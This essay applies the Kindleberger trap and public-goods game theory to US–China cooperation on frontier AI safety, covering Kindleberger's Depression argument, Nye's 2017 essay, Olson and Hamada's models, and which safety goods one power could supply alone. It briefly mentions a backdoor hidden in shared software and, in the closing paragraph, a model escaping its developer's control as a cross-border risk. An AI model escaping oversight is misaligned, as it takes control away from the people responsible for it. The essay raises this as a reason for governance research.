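# The Kindleberger trap in United States–China relations over AI governance

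## What Kindleberger and Nye argued

The Kindleberger trap is the danger that neither an established leading power nor a rising one supplies the global public goods that international order depends on. The American political scientist Joseph Nye introduced the term in *The Kindleberger Trap* (2017), a short essay on how China might use its growing power. He named it after Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had traced the severity of the Great Depression to a gap in leadership, when Britain could no longer hold the world economy together and the United States did not yet choose to. Nye extended Kindleberger's argument from money and trade to international order in general. A newer question is whether the governance of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) is falling into a similar gap, with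 the United States as the established power and China as the rising one.

### Public goods and who pays for them

*A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008), a history of Kindleberger's theory, defines the two properties that make something a public good. Non-rivalry means that one person's use does not seriously reduce what is left for others. Two pedestrians can use the same street lamp without either losing light, and one country's ships can use the sea lanes without making them less open to others. Non-excludability means that those who did not pay still benefit. A city that cleans its air cannot keep it from residents who don't pay their taxes, and countries that cut their emissions cannot keep a stable climate from countries that did not.

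A global public good has both properties and reaches all countries. Financial stability is an example. Free riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to pay for it, as Nye says the United States did between the world wars. The leading power, which international relations theory calls a hegemon, is the state with the most capacity to supply global public goods. It may pay for a good by itself because it gains the most from it. Britain before 1914 and the United States after 1945 are the usual examples.

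Few real goods fit the definition of a public good cleanly, and the ones Kindleberger cared about do not. Emergency credit and open markets are both excludable, because a lender can turn away a borrower and a country can close its market to a particular exporter. But nobody can exclude others from the stability that follows when some country provides them.

### Kindleberger's account of the Depression

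In 1947 Kindleberger was in charge of German and Austrian economic affairs at the State Department, where he and two colleagues drafted the proposal behind the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe. He then taught at MIT for thirty-three years. Cohen thinks Kindleberger's government years mattered more to his argument than any theory he had read, and describes the argument as "the Marshall Plan writ large".

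He made that argument in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973). He held that the slump was so wide, deep and long because no country took responsibility for steadying the international economy. *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, by Eichengreen and DeLong, reproduces a passage in which he names three things that a stabilising power does. The events he later recounted in *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988) give an idea of what it meant for each to be missing.

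- It keeps a relatively open market for distress goods, meaning goods that producers have to sell at once for whatever they will fetch. After the crash of 1929, American banks cut off credit for commodities arriving in New York, and the prices of coffee, cocoa, copper, rubber and several others fell by 10 to 25 percent, a heavy blow to the countries that exported them. In June 1930 Congress passed the Hawley-Smoot tariff, and more than forty countries retaliated.
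- It lends abroad for the long term, and lends more when business is bad. American lending moved the wrong way. The stock market boom that began in 1928 pushed up interest rates in New York and choked off loans to Germany, Australia and Argentina, which depended on them. New foreign bond issues sank to $80 million in the third quarter of 1929, recovered to $430 million in the second quarter of 1930, and then faltered as investors fled to safer assets.
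- It discounts in a crisis, which means advancing cash against sound assets when everyone is trying to sell. In May 1931 a wave of bank failures started in Austria and spread to Germany, Britain, Japan and back to the United States. The Bank for International Settlements tried to organise a rescue for Austria, but it had only just opened and was too small. The Bank of England said that Britain was too weak to lend more.

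Kwan's *Watch Out for the Kindleberger Trap* gives a longer list of five functions, adding the defence of currency values and the coordination of economic policy between countries.

Kindleberger summarised 1929 as "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". Eichengreen and DeLong explain that Britain had become a middle power in relative decline and no longer had the resources to lead. "Couldn't" may be a little generous, though. Kirkus Reviews, in its 1973 review of Kindleberger's book, described a Britain that was worried about the pound and jobs at home and "turned away from a leading world role" in favour of the Commonwealth and freedom to manage its own currency.

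The American side is harder to pin down because the literature describes at least three kinds of unwillingness. Washington may have put domestic interests first, been isolationist, or not understood that stability now depended on it. As evidence of isolationism, Kwan notes that the United States refused to join the League of Nations. On the third explanation, Kindleberger wrote in 1988 that in 1931 neither the United States nor France had yet grasped that it had duties beyond its own borders. The difference matters to anyone using the 1930s as a guide, because a country that has not understood its position can learn. The United States apparently did, since it took on all three functions after 1945.

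Kindleberger drew from this episode the general rule that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". *Hegemonic stability theory*, an empirical assessment of the idea, explains that in a world of only small and medium-sized countries, each is tempted to free ride on the others, so too little stability is provided. Only a very large country has both the power and the motive to provide it alone. Political scientists developed this idea into hegemonic stability theory. Kindleberger's leader carries more than its share of the burden, but in the versions by Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner, the leader serves its own national interest and may force others to contribute.

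In 1973 Kindleberger saw three good futures: renewed American leadership, European leadership, or the transfer of real authority to international institutions, which he thought the most attractive and perhaps the least likely. He also saw three bad ones: the United States and Europe might fight over leadership; one might be unable to lead and the other unwilling, as in 1929; or each might keep a veto over the other's plans without proposing anything constructive itself. These are still the main ways the United States and China could fail to supply international public goods.

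### The objection from the gold standard

Kindleberger's case rests on comparing a stable system before 1914, when Britain was in charge, with an unstable one afterwards, when nobody was. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen rejected the idea that Britain was in charge. In *The gold standard and the great depression*, he argues that the pre-war gold standard, under which central banks exchanged their currencies for gold at a fixed price, was a "decentralized, multipolar system" held together by credibility and cooperation.

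Credibility worked through investors. Nobody doubted that the central banks of Britain, France and Germany would defend their currencies, so when one of these currencies weakened, investors bought it expecting a gain, and their buying pushed the price back up. Cooperation dealt with problems that no single bank could solve. A central bank that cut its interest rate alone would lose gold to the others, so the Bank of England cut first as a signal, and the others followed. This form of leadership cost Britain little, because it guided the other countries without financing them.

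In serious crises, Britain was more likely to need help than to give it. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, cites a finding from Kindleberger's own research that complicates his argument: in 1873, 1890 and 1907 the Bank of England would have been the "borrower of last resort", with Paris as the lender. Some emergency credit was also available in 1931, when Britain quickly raised $650 million in New York and Paris. In total, a coalition of creditors with no dominant power among them lent the countries under pressure about $1 billion in short-term credit, roughly a tenth of international short-term debt. Whether a larger sum would have saved the pound depends on whether investors had merely panicked or had spotted a real imbalance, which historians dispute.

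Eichengreen goes further in *Golden Fetters*, arguing that the gold standard itself was a central cause of the worldwide slump. Because exchange rates were fixed and capital could move, a rise in American interest rates forced other central banks to raise theirs or lose gold. The commitment to gold then kept governments from rescuing their banks, and recovery came only after they abandoned it. If this is right, a leading country that lent generously to keep others on gold might have prolonged the slump. Ten years later, in *Still Fettered After All These Years*, Eichengreen (2002) described a near-consensus that blamed the slump on a combination of the gold standard, mistakes by the Federal Reserve and banking crises, though he conceded that not every economist gave gold as much weight as he did.

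The political scientist Robert Keohane, whose critique Cohen calls devastating, also pointed out a logical weakness in the theory, which is that nothing in the reasoning about free riding limits the supplier to a single state. A few states can do the job together if each makes its contribution depend on the others'. Duncan Snidal extended the point and called the theory of hegemonic stability "a special case".

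Kindleberger's critics, including Eichengreen, still accepted much of his argument. Eichengreen's 1987 paper treats the interwar years as the best evidence for the importance of a leader. Without a dominant central bank or effective coordination, countries competed for gold. By the end of 1932, France and the United States together held nearly 63 percent of the world's monetary gold, while deflation spread everywhere else. In *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis* (1996), Eichengreen defended Kindleberger's view that financial markets are prone to panics that cross borders and need international management. He called it "a secondary question" whether a leader or a group manages them. By 2012, he and DeLong counted the importance of hegemony among Kindleberger's three main lessons.

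The rule of "one stabilizer" is probably wrong as a general law, but its underlying claim that somebody has to supply certain goods has held up much better. The trap is therefore narrower than its name suggests, because two powers fall into it only if neither leads and they also fail to cooperate.

The scholars who built on Kindleberger in the 1970s and 1980s mostly assumed, wrongly, that American dominance was ending. The country's share of world output had fallen from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter in 1975, but much of that fall came from other countries recovering from the war, and the decline levelled off. Cohen, who admits he made the same mistake, now calls the premise "something of a canard".

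### Nye's essay of January 2017

Project Syndicate, a service that distributes commentary to newspapers, published Nye's essay eleven days before Donald Trump first took office. In it, Nye warned the incoming administration of two dangers from China. The Kindleberger trap was the less well known of the two.

Nye argues that small countries have little reason to contribute to global public goods because their contributions are too small to affect whether they benefit. A state with one percent of the world economy can withhold its share and enjoy almost the same stability as before. The largest powers can notice the difference their contributions make, so Nye concludes that it is rational for them to lead, and that the world gets too little of these goods when they do not.

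If leading is rational for the largest country, the United States should have led in the 1930s. Nye does not directly explain why it didn't, but he writes that after Britain weakened, an isolationist United States "continued to be a free rider". The word "continued" suggests that a country that developed under another country's protection may keep the habits of a small state for some time after it has become a large one. This is an inference from one verb, but it would also explain why Nye turned to China, which had prospered inside an order that it did not create.

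Nye differs from Kindleberger in holding that coalitions led by the largest powers supply global public goods, which leaves room for the cooperation that Eichengreen stressed. He also makes a much broader historical claim. Kindleberger set out to explain why a depression was so severe, whereas Nye attributes "depression, genocide, and world war" to the missing leader. A short essay could hardly defend all of these causal claims, and historians dispute even the first, that the lack of a leader led to the depression.

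Nye found China's record mixed. He credited China for its role in the United Nations, where it had become the second-largest funder of peacekeeping forces and had joined programmes on Ebola and climate change, and for launching the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015. The bank followed international rules and worked with the World Bank, although some saw it as a rival to that institution. He weighed this against China's rejection of a 2016 arbitration ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. He concluded that Beijing wanted more influence within the existing order and was not trying to overthrow it.

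People remember the essay for Nye's warning about a China that seems "too weak rather than too strong". He was concerned more with China's conduct than with its capability. In *Importance of skilled leadership*, Nye (2019) writes that China "may act too weakly" and refuse to contribute. Some later writers do use "weak" to describe capability; Kwan, for instance, argues that China still lacks the strength to fill the gap. The distinction matters because a country's growth may remedy a lack of capability without changing a habit of not contributing.

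Nye thought the outcome also depended on what Washington did. He asked whether China would become a disruptive free rider "if pressed and isolated by Trump's policy". By 2019 he was asking whether both governments would develop attitudes that let them produce global public goods together, which he thought "far from clear". He added that the rise of other countries would make collective action harder to organise in any case.

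### Two traps, and neither of them fate

The better known of Nye's two dangers was the Thucydides trap, in which an established power becomes so afraid of a rising one that the two go to war. It is named after the ancient Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. The political scientist Graham Allison, who popularised the phrase, counted sixteen cases since 1500 in which a rising power confronted an established one, and found that twelve ended in major war.

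In the Thucydides trap, China as the rising power does too much and the United States overreacts, whereas in the Kindleberger trap China does too little and nobody makes up the difference. Policies against one trap can make the other more likely, as Nye's remark about isolating China implies. If the United States treats every Chinese initiative as a bid for dominance, Beijing has less reason to contribute.

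Nye spends almost half of the essay criticizing the idea of the Thucydides trap. He questions Allison's count because it is unclear what makes a case. For example, Britain let Prussia build a German empire in the middle of Europe but fought Germany in 1914, which could be one case or two. The First World War also had other causes, including German fear of Russia and Austrian fear of Slavic nationalism. Nye doubts even the original example, citing the historian Donald Kagan, who found that Athenian power was not growing before the war of 431 BC and blamed bad decisions instead. Nye writes that metaphors can be useful as warnings, but "they become dangerous when they convey a sense of historical inexorableness".

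He aims that sentence at Allison's trap, but it applies just as well to his own. Allison drew on sixteen historical episodes, while the Kindleberger trap rests on one, and economists have argued over how to interpret it for half a century. The trap is better read as a question to ask about a particular good (who provides it, and what happens if they stop?) than as a prediction about what great powers will do.

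The economists Marco Buti and Moreno Bertoldi (2026) applied the two metaphors in a way that Nye had not considered. They were writing after a summit at which Xi Jinping asked Trump whether their countries could overcome the Thucydides trap, and proposed a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". *The US, China and the Kindleberger Trap* accepts that the United States and China, acting as a "G2", may well avoid war. But settling their own quarrel would not in itself provide anything for other countries, and Buti and Bertoldi judge that neither power is ready to bear the cost of security, the climate transition, financial stability or a rules-based multilateral system. In their account, Trump is extracting resources from allies and the rest of the world, while Xi is counting on American mistakes to speed China's rise and is building a superpower that makes others dependent on it.

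Nye's doubts in 2017 were mainly about China, but Buti and Bertoldi doubt both powers. Nye feared that hostility would push China into free riding, whereas they argue that the neglect continues even when relations improve. If they are right, summits and warm language between Washington and Beijing are poor evidence that the trap is being avoided, and a better test is whether other countries receive any public goods. The piece is a short commentary and offers no measurements, so its judgement of the two leaders' motives is informed opinion. Buti and Bertoldi suggest that a broad group of countries could supply the goods instead, and they hope that Europe will assemble one.

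### The term reaches AI

Nye does not mention AI in the 2017 essay, and most writers who have used his term since apply it to trade, money, security or climate. Some discuss it alongside AI. *The AI Race Through a Geopolitical Lens*, which the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge published in or before June 2025, describes the contest in chips, data centres and adoption at length, then introduces the Kindleberger trap as the less familiar companion of the Thucydides trap. It lists the trading and monetary systems, peacekeeping, and freedom of movement and navigation as the public goods at risk. It does not include AI safety among them, and treats AI as something the two powers compete over while those older goods decay.

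Brookings' *Global economic governance* (2026) starts from the world economy, where it says both traps "loom large" and China is "both unable and unwilling" to take over as leader. But it insists that the traps "are not destiny", and it names AI governance as one of the areas where smaller groups of willing countries could make progress while the major powers are deadlocked. It treats AI governance as a good that somebody ought to supply, but does not explain who would pay for it or why the two largest powers might decline to.

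The claim that frontier AI governance is falling into the trap is therefore an inference from Kindleberger and Nye, and anyone making it has to establish some things that they could largely take for granted. By the summer of 1931, the damage from having no international lender was visible in one capital after another, and everyone knew roughly what such a lender would do. The worst harms people fear from frontier AI are still forecasts, and governments disagree about what preventing them would require. A government can therefore doubt that the public good is worth providing, as well as hope that the other side will provide it.

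## Why each power may leave AI safety to the other

Nye expected the largest countries to contribute to global public goods because they can see the effect of their own contributions. The reasoning is more complicated with two large countries, since each can also see that the other has a reason to contribute. The economist Mancur Olson worked out most of this logic in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) for groups of any kind, from lobbies to military alliances.

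### When one country will pay alone

Olson sorted groups by how much each member gains from a shared good and whether the others notice what it contributes.

- In a privileged group, at least one member gains so much that it would rather pay the whole cost than go without. Olson presumed that such a group gets its good, even if nobody organises anything.
- In an intermediate group, nobody gains enough to pay alone, but the members are few enough to notice who contributes. They cannot get the good without some coordination, and they may fail to get it at all.
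- In a latent group, there are so many members that nobody notices a missing contribution. The group gets nothing unless someone forces the members to pay or offers a "selective incentive", meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member contributes.

Hegemonic stability theory treats the world as a privileged group in which the leading power provides public goods. The Kindleberger trap is most obviously a danger when the world has become an intermediate group and its two largest members fail to coordinate.

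Whether a country will pay for a public good alone depends on the good as well as the country's size. It will pay if its share of the benefit is worth more to it than the whole cost, so a country that receives a quarter of the world's benefit will pay for any good worth more than four times its cost. People who fear a catastrophe from frontier AI usually think that preventing one is worth far more than that. If both governments agreed, the United States and China would each have a reason to pay alone, and the trap would be hard to explain. Anyone who thinks the two powers are falling into it therefore needs another reason for them to hold back. They may doubt the danger, each may be waiting for the other, or they may dislike helping a rival. The main sacrifice may also be lost time in a race, which would be a rival explanation to the trap.

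Size still matters for goods whose benefits exceed their costs by less. In *A Simple Analytic of a Selfish Hegemon*, Hamada (1995) compared the leading power to the lord of a manor, who pays for irrigation, roads and courts out of self-interest because he owns most of the land. The small farmers use them for free. If his holding shrinks, he pays for less. In Hamada's two-country model, people divide their income between private consumption and a public good, and each government takes the other's contribution as given when it chooses its own. The equations imply that the smaller country contributes nothing until it has two-fifths of the combined population. By then supply has fallen to three-fifths of the best amount, and it does not rise again as the two countries approach equal size.

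So a rising power may free ride until it is two-thirds the size of the leader, even if it acts in good faith and has none of the leftover small-state habits that Nye hinted at.

### Two powers and one bill

Hamada's countries end up with too little because each decides by itself. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued that hegemonic theory depends on this assumption, and that the assumption is probably false because a few large states can act together. In his simple models, a hegemon's decline can even leave the world better off and distribute the gains more fairly.

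The following example illustrates the disagreement with invented numbers, which are not estimates about AI. Suppose that a good costs 1 and is worth 2.5 to the world, and that each power receives some share of that benefit. The table shows what each power has left after paying.

| Shares of the benefit | One power pays everything | They split the cost evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 | Leader 0.25, follower 0.25 | Leader 0.75, follower −0.25 |
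| 0.35 and 0.35 | Payer −0.125, other power 0.875 | 0.375 each |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | Payer 0.125, other power 1.125 | 0.625 each |

With shares of 0.5 and 0.1, the leader receives 1.25 and pays 1, for a net gain of 0.25. The two therefore form a privileged group, in which the leader pays for the good alone and the follower benefits without paying.

Now suppose the leader declines and its rival rises until each has a share of 0.35. Each would receive 0.875 from the good, so either would lose 0.125 by paying for it alone. If they split the cost, each would gain 0.375. Their choice depends on whether a half-funded good has any value.

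If AI safety is all or nothing, half the money buys none of it. A government that expects the other to pay its half does best to pay too, since it gains 0.375 instead of 0. If it expects the other not to pay, paying its own half would lose it 0.5. The two stable outcomes are therefore that both pay or that neither does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. The governments' interests don't conflict, so for both to pay, each only has to believe that the other will.

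The problem is worse if the powers buy the good in units. Suppose each power can buy one unit, which costs 1 and is worth 2.5 to the world, including 0.875 to each power. If both buy, each receives 1.75, pays 1 and keeps 0.75. A power that doesn't buy gets 0.875 if the other buys and 0 if the other doesn't, while a power that buys alone loses 0.125. Not buying is better by 0.125 whatever the other does, so neither buys, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 0.75. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a power that was certain the other would buy would still do better not to. The two need some way to make each purchase depend on the other's. Keohane (1982) pointed out in *The demand for international regimes*, though, that large countries have more reason than small ones to organise such an arrangement.

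With shares of 0.45, either power would pay alone, because it would still gain 0.125. But it would gain 1.125 if the other paid, so each has a strong reason to wait. Olson noted in a footnote that every member might refuse to pay on the mistaken assumption that somebody else will, though he doubted that they would all keep making this mistake. In the textbook solution for two players who cannot talk to each other, and who would waste a payment if both paid in full, each pays with a probability of one in nine, so about 79 percent of the time nobody pays. Two countries that can each afford the good may therefore supply it less reliably than one country that knows nobody else will pay. Olson's expectation that members would learn from the mistake is also more plausible for roads and irrigation than for AI, where the first mistake could do great damage.

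The same example shows how Snidal could be right that decline helps. Suppose a second unit of the good also costs 1 but adds only 1.6 to the world's benefit. The old leader would get 0.8 from it and so won't buy it. Even together, the leader and the follower would get only 0.96. Two powers that each receive a 0.35 share of the world's benefit would get 1.12 between them, slightly more than the cost, so they would gain by buying the second unit together. A lone leader stops buying when the next unit would cost more than the leader would gain from it, but two large powers can buy more if they cooperate.

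Snidal's critics have mostly disputed his condition. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, supported his conclusion but thought his defence of it ill-founded, and built a different model to reach it. Hausken and Plumper (1997), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, showed that joint leadership can be stable without a binding agreement, and that former free riders can have good reason to start contributing. But their model usually has several stable outcomes in which different countries contribute, and each country prefers one in which it contributes less, so a dispute over who contributes can delay a good that everyone wants. Hausken and Plumper had in mind the United States, Japan and the European Community, which were allies.

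### Whether the two governments need trust or enforcement

Summits and public statements may be enough if AI safety is more like the all-or-nothing good, because in an assurance game they change what each side expects. If it is more like the good that comes in units, the two powers face a prisoner's dilemma, and summits and statements change nothing unless each side can check what the other does and respond.

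*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares coordination failures in different fields, does not settle whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. It suggests that developers and states choosing between slowing down for safety and accelerating may face an assurance problem. It also lists two obstacles: software is hard to verify, and no global authority exists. These obstacles matter in both games but are much more damaging in a prisoner's dilemma.

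Research on climate change suggests that whether a country leaves the work to others depends partly on how much people know about the danger. Suppose everyone knows that catastrophe follows above a certain level of warming, and that the world can't stay below it unless both China and the United States cut emissions. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that this is a coordination game, in which each country has a reason to cut if it is confident that enough others will. When nobody knows where the danger point is, a country's cuts only make catastrophe a little less likely, and the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

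In experiments, uncertainty about a threshold has sharply reduced groups' success in reaching it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups of ten people could contribute chips to a common pool. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 80 percent of the groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between 145 and 155, 40 percent did, and when the range was 140 to 160, none did.

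Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning could help groups that started without knowing the threshold. They gave 240 people $40 each, divided them into groups of six, and had them play for ten rounds. Some groups began knowing only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and halfway through they unexpectedly received a better estimate. An estimate within 10 percent of the true figure increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, although not reliably, while an estimate within 30 percent did not help.

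Nobody can place the danger point for frontier AI within 10 percent, and there is no agreed unit for measuring it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws on the same research and concludes that AI safety has the same weakness, because developers and governments will invest too little as long as they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and cannot see how the others would respond. Experiments with students and university staff are weak evidence about governments, which deal with each other for decades and have far more to lose. Still, the experiments suggest that the all-or-nothing version of the example is the optimistic one. They also suggest that better knowledge of the risks could be worth funding partly because it makes other cooperation easier, but only if the knowledge is quite precise.

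### What rivalry changes

The example so far assumes that neither government cares what the other gains, but rivals usually do. A simple way to include this is to multiply the rival's net gain by a weight between 0 and 1 and subtract the result from a government's own net gain. At a weight of 0, the rival's gain doesn't matter. At 1, a government dislikes a gain for its rival as much as it likes an equal gain for itself.

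A leader with a share of 0.5 keeps 0.25 when it pays alone. If the rival's share is 0.1, the rival also gains 0.25, and the leader still pays at any weight below 1 on the rival's gain. If the rival's share is 0.35, the rival gains 0.875, and the leader pays only at weights below about 0.29. If the two powers have shares of 0.45 each, either one pays alone only at weights below about 0.11. When the shares are this close, a little rivalry is enough to stop a country from paying for a good that its main competitor would enjoy for free.

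An even split between equals can withstand much more rivalry. Both powers gain the same amount, so the deal remains worth having as long as each puts a weight below 1 on the other's gain. As rivalry grows, one-sided leadership therefore stops being worthwhile before a reciprocal deal does. If this is roughly how Washington and Beijing think, a country that wants the other to contribute should propose an exchange rather than lead by example.

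Reciprocal deals are also difficult. The result for an even split holds only if the two powers gain equally. If their shares are 0.5 and 0.35 and they split the cost evenly, they gain 0.75 and 0.375, and the smaller power refuses at any weight above 0.5. They could equalise their gains by having the larger power pay about 0.69 of the cost, but to find that figure each must know what the good is worth to the other. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, argued that a deal could in theory make both states better off and leave the balance of power unchanged, but that this was unlikely in practice because they would have to know each other's preferences and agree on a common scale for comparing gains. She argued more generally that Snidal and other critics of hegemonic theory had overstated their case, and that the theory's most serious flaw was its neglect of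 the politics of trade between states with no government above them.

Rivalry also makes cheating more tempting. When the good comes in units and both governments have agreed to buy, a government without rivalry gains 0.125 by cheating. At a rivalry weight of 0.5, it gains about 0.56 because it also benefits from its rival's loss. If each side threatens to stop buying permanently after the other cheats once, the threat deters a government without rivalry as long as it values the next round at more than about 14 percent of the current one. At a weight of 0.5, that threshold rises to 60 percent. A government that expects AI to settle the contest within a few years may not value the next round that highly.

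Nobody has measured how much weight either government gives to the other's gains, and it surely varies with what is at stake. American officials would hardly begrudge China the benefit of avoiding an AI catastrophe. They have more reason to object if the same safety work also improves Chinese models.

### Safety work that also improves AI

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., March 2025) examines how far public-goods theory fits AI. Its sixteen contributors came from institutions including Oxford University, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tsinghua University and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. The paper describes several layers of goods rather than a single counterpart to clean air or a stable climate. The technical layer is the safety and reliability of AI systems themselves, along with tools such as open-source tests. Above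 it are a layer of knowledge about what AI can do and how it fails, and an institutional layer of governance frameworks and procedures for responding to incidents.

They also distinguish AI safety from the means of producing it. Computing power, research money and specialist staff are limited, and whoever controls them can withhold them. A country may want to keep a testing tool secret to preserve a technological advantage, even though sharing it would make AI safer for everyone.

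Blomquist and colleagues use Olson's idea of a privileged group to argue that great powers might supply some AI safety without meaning to help anyone else, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves. But they warn that such decisions, taken separately, could also encourage the powers to race. They also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which many safety measures require advanced AI or help to produce it. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, may help people both oversee the model and build a more powerful one.

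The authors list work that they think developers can separate from capability, including:

- tools that detect harmful output
- testing protocols
- procedures for handling incidents
- transparency tools for auditing and explaining a model's behaviour
- shutdown mechanisms and access controls

Their other list contains technical alignment research, reliability improvements, evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning, and methods for supervising systems too complex for people to check unaided. The line between the two lists is blurry. Evaluation appears on both, and they conclude that people could credibly separate interpretability, their main example of overlap, from capability. The lists would therefore give only rough guidance to a government deciding what to share with a rival.

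Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also considered four risks of cooperating in each area: that joint work advances AI capabilities everywhere, that it helps the rival in particular, that it exposes secrets, and that it gives the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. One of their examples of overlap between safety and capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models both safer and more useful. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer.

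They judged verification and shared protocols less risky than the other areas. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it, and the methods for doing so usually don't improve the system. Shared protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Joint infrastructure and joint evaluations looked harder. For example, a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may involve information that no government wants to give a rival.

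Testing therefore looks fairly safe on Blomquist and colleagues' list and fairly risky on Bucknall and colleagues', because the two groups asked different questions. A test may do nothing for a model's abilities and still reveal what a government knows about weapons. In the worked example, safety work that also improves capabilities increases the rival's gain, while work that exposes secrets increases the loss to the country that pays for it. Both make paying alone less attractive, but a country can avoid much of the loss from exposed secrets by choosing what to share.

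Cooperation has continued. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese researchers overtook British researchers in 2017 as the most frequent foreign co-authors of American work on AI safety, and kept that position. However, most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, and the two governments cooperated much less than their academics did.

### Which goods a leader can supply alone

A rich enough country could buy only some public goods by itself, although the argument so far assumes it could buy any of them. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that economists usually added up everyone's contributions to find the total supply of a public good, but that some goods work differently.

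For an aggregate-effort good, the amount provided depends on the sum of all contributions, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. For a weakest-link good, it depends on the smallest contribution. If each landowner maintains one stretch of a flood wall, the wall protects them only as well as its lowest stretch. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. A review of the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives the example of a system for diverting an asteroid, where one success protects the whole world.

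These differences affect how tempting it is to free ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding on weakest-link goods and the most on best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. Anyone who holds back on a weakest-link good loses it, so leaving it to others is pointless. With a best-shot good, a second contribution adds nothing, so everyone who could make the first would rather someone else did. The two powers with shares of 0.45 are in this position.

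But a weakest-link good is only as large as the smallest contribution. If the follower contributes nothing, the leader gets nothing back however much it spends, so its large share of the benefit no longer gives it a reason to lead. The most it can do is pay for the follower's part. Suppose that the two powers in the first row of the table must each spend 0.5 before anyone benefits. The follower would lose 0.25 and refuse. The leader would gain 0.75, so it could cover the follower's loss and still come out ahead. This works only if the follower agrees, and a government that distrusts the leader may not want the leader's money or experts in its laboratories.

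Blomquist and colleagues apply the same scheme to AI. They treat the development of safety standards as an aggregate effort, basic safeguards and monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI as a weakest link, and breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) as a best shot. The next table, which is mostly inference, extends their scheme to safety rules, incident warning, scientific assessment (a shared, regularly updated expert account of AI's capabilities and risks) and safety research.

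| Good | How contributions combine | What one power can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Close to weakest-link, because a dangerous model from the laxest developer threatens everyone | Reduce the risk from its own developers |
| Incident warning | Weakest-link for the channel, which needs both ends; aggregate-effort for the warnings | Warn about incidents it can see |
| Scientific assessment | Best-shot for the writing; aggregate-effort for the evidence | Publish a good report with gaps in it |
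| Safety research | Best-shot for breakthroughs; aggregate-effort for routine progress | Almost everything, if others then use the results |

Safety rules are only close to the pure weakest-link type. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, use the term "weaker-link" for milder cases, in which the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still add something, and they think such cases are common. Suppose, for illustration, that developers in each of two countries have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that strict rules would cut this to 1 percent. With no rules, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 percent. If one country adopts strict rules, the chance falls to about 11 percent, and if both do, to about 2 percent. The first country's rules make itself and everyone else safer, but nothing more it does at home can bring the total below the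 10 percent that comes from abroad.

The trap therefore takes different forms for different goods. Each power may wait for the other to fund safety research, but one country could end that problem by paying for the research itself. Safety rules and the incident channel (the agreed US–China line for warning each other of serious AI incidents) need more than one willing country, so Kindleberger's remedy of a single stabiliser suits them far less well.

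### Is AI safety really a public good?

Someone could object that much of what people call AI safety is an ordinary private good. A company with reliable models will win customers and avoid lawsuits, so it has good reason to pay for safety itself. Other parts look like a club good, which members can share without using it up and can withhold from outsiders. Allied countries, for example, could share safety techniques only with each other. If the objection is right, AI safety doesn't need a leading power to provide it, so there is no Kindleberger trap.

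The political scientist John Conybeare raised the same objection to Kindleberger's theory, pointing out that countries can be excluded from open markets. Hausken and Plumper accept that trade is not a pure public good, but they answer that exclusion takes a deliberate political act and costs money to monitor and enforce. As long as nobody is excluded, open markets work much like a public good.

AI companies do have a private motive to provide safety. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as machines do more of the work, checking that work becomes the scarce resource, and companies that can do it reliably will have an advantage that competitors find hard to copy. But their model still predicts too little safety, because companies will deploy systems nobody has properly checked when they keep the gains and everyone shares the risk. The paper recommends that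 governments treat the means of verification as a public good and make companies liable for rare but severe harm. The model is theoretical, and how much safety the profit motive will produce in practice remains an open question.

Mengesha makes a similar point about preparing for failures that prevention misses. Preparation benefits society broadly, but the burden falls on whoever slows development, restricts how people use a product, or keeps emergency capacity ready. Developers may also prefer to stay vague about what they would do in a crisis because this leaves them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

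The objection does narrow the subject. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice in one country, its maker and that country's government have most of the reasons they need to fix it. Protection from failures that cross borders, such as a model escaping its developer's control, remains a global public good. A country that provides this protection cannot stop others from benefiting. The trap can therefore apply to only a small part of what is called AI safety.

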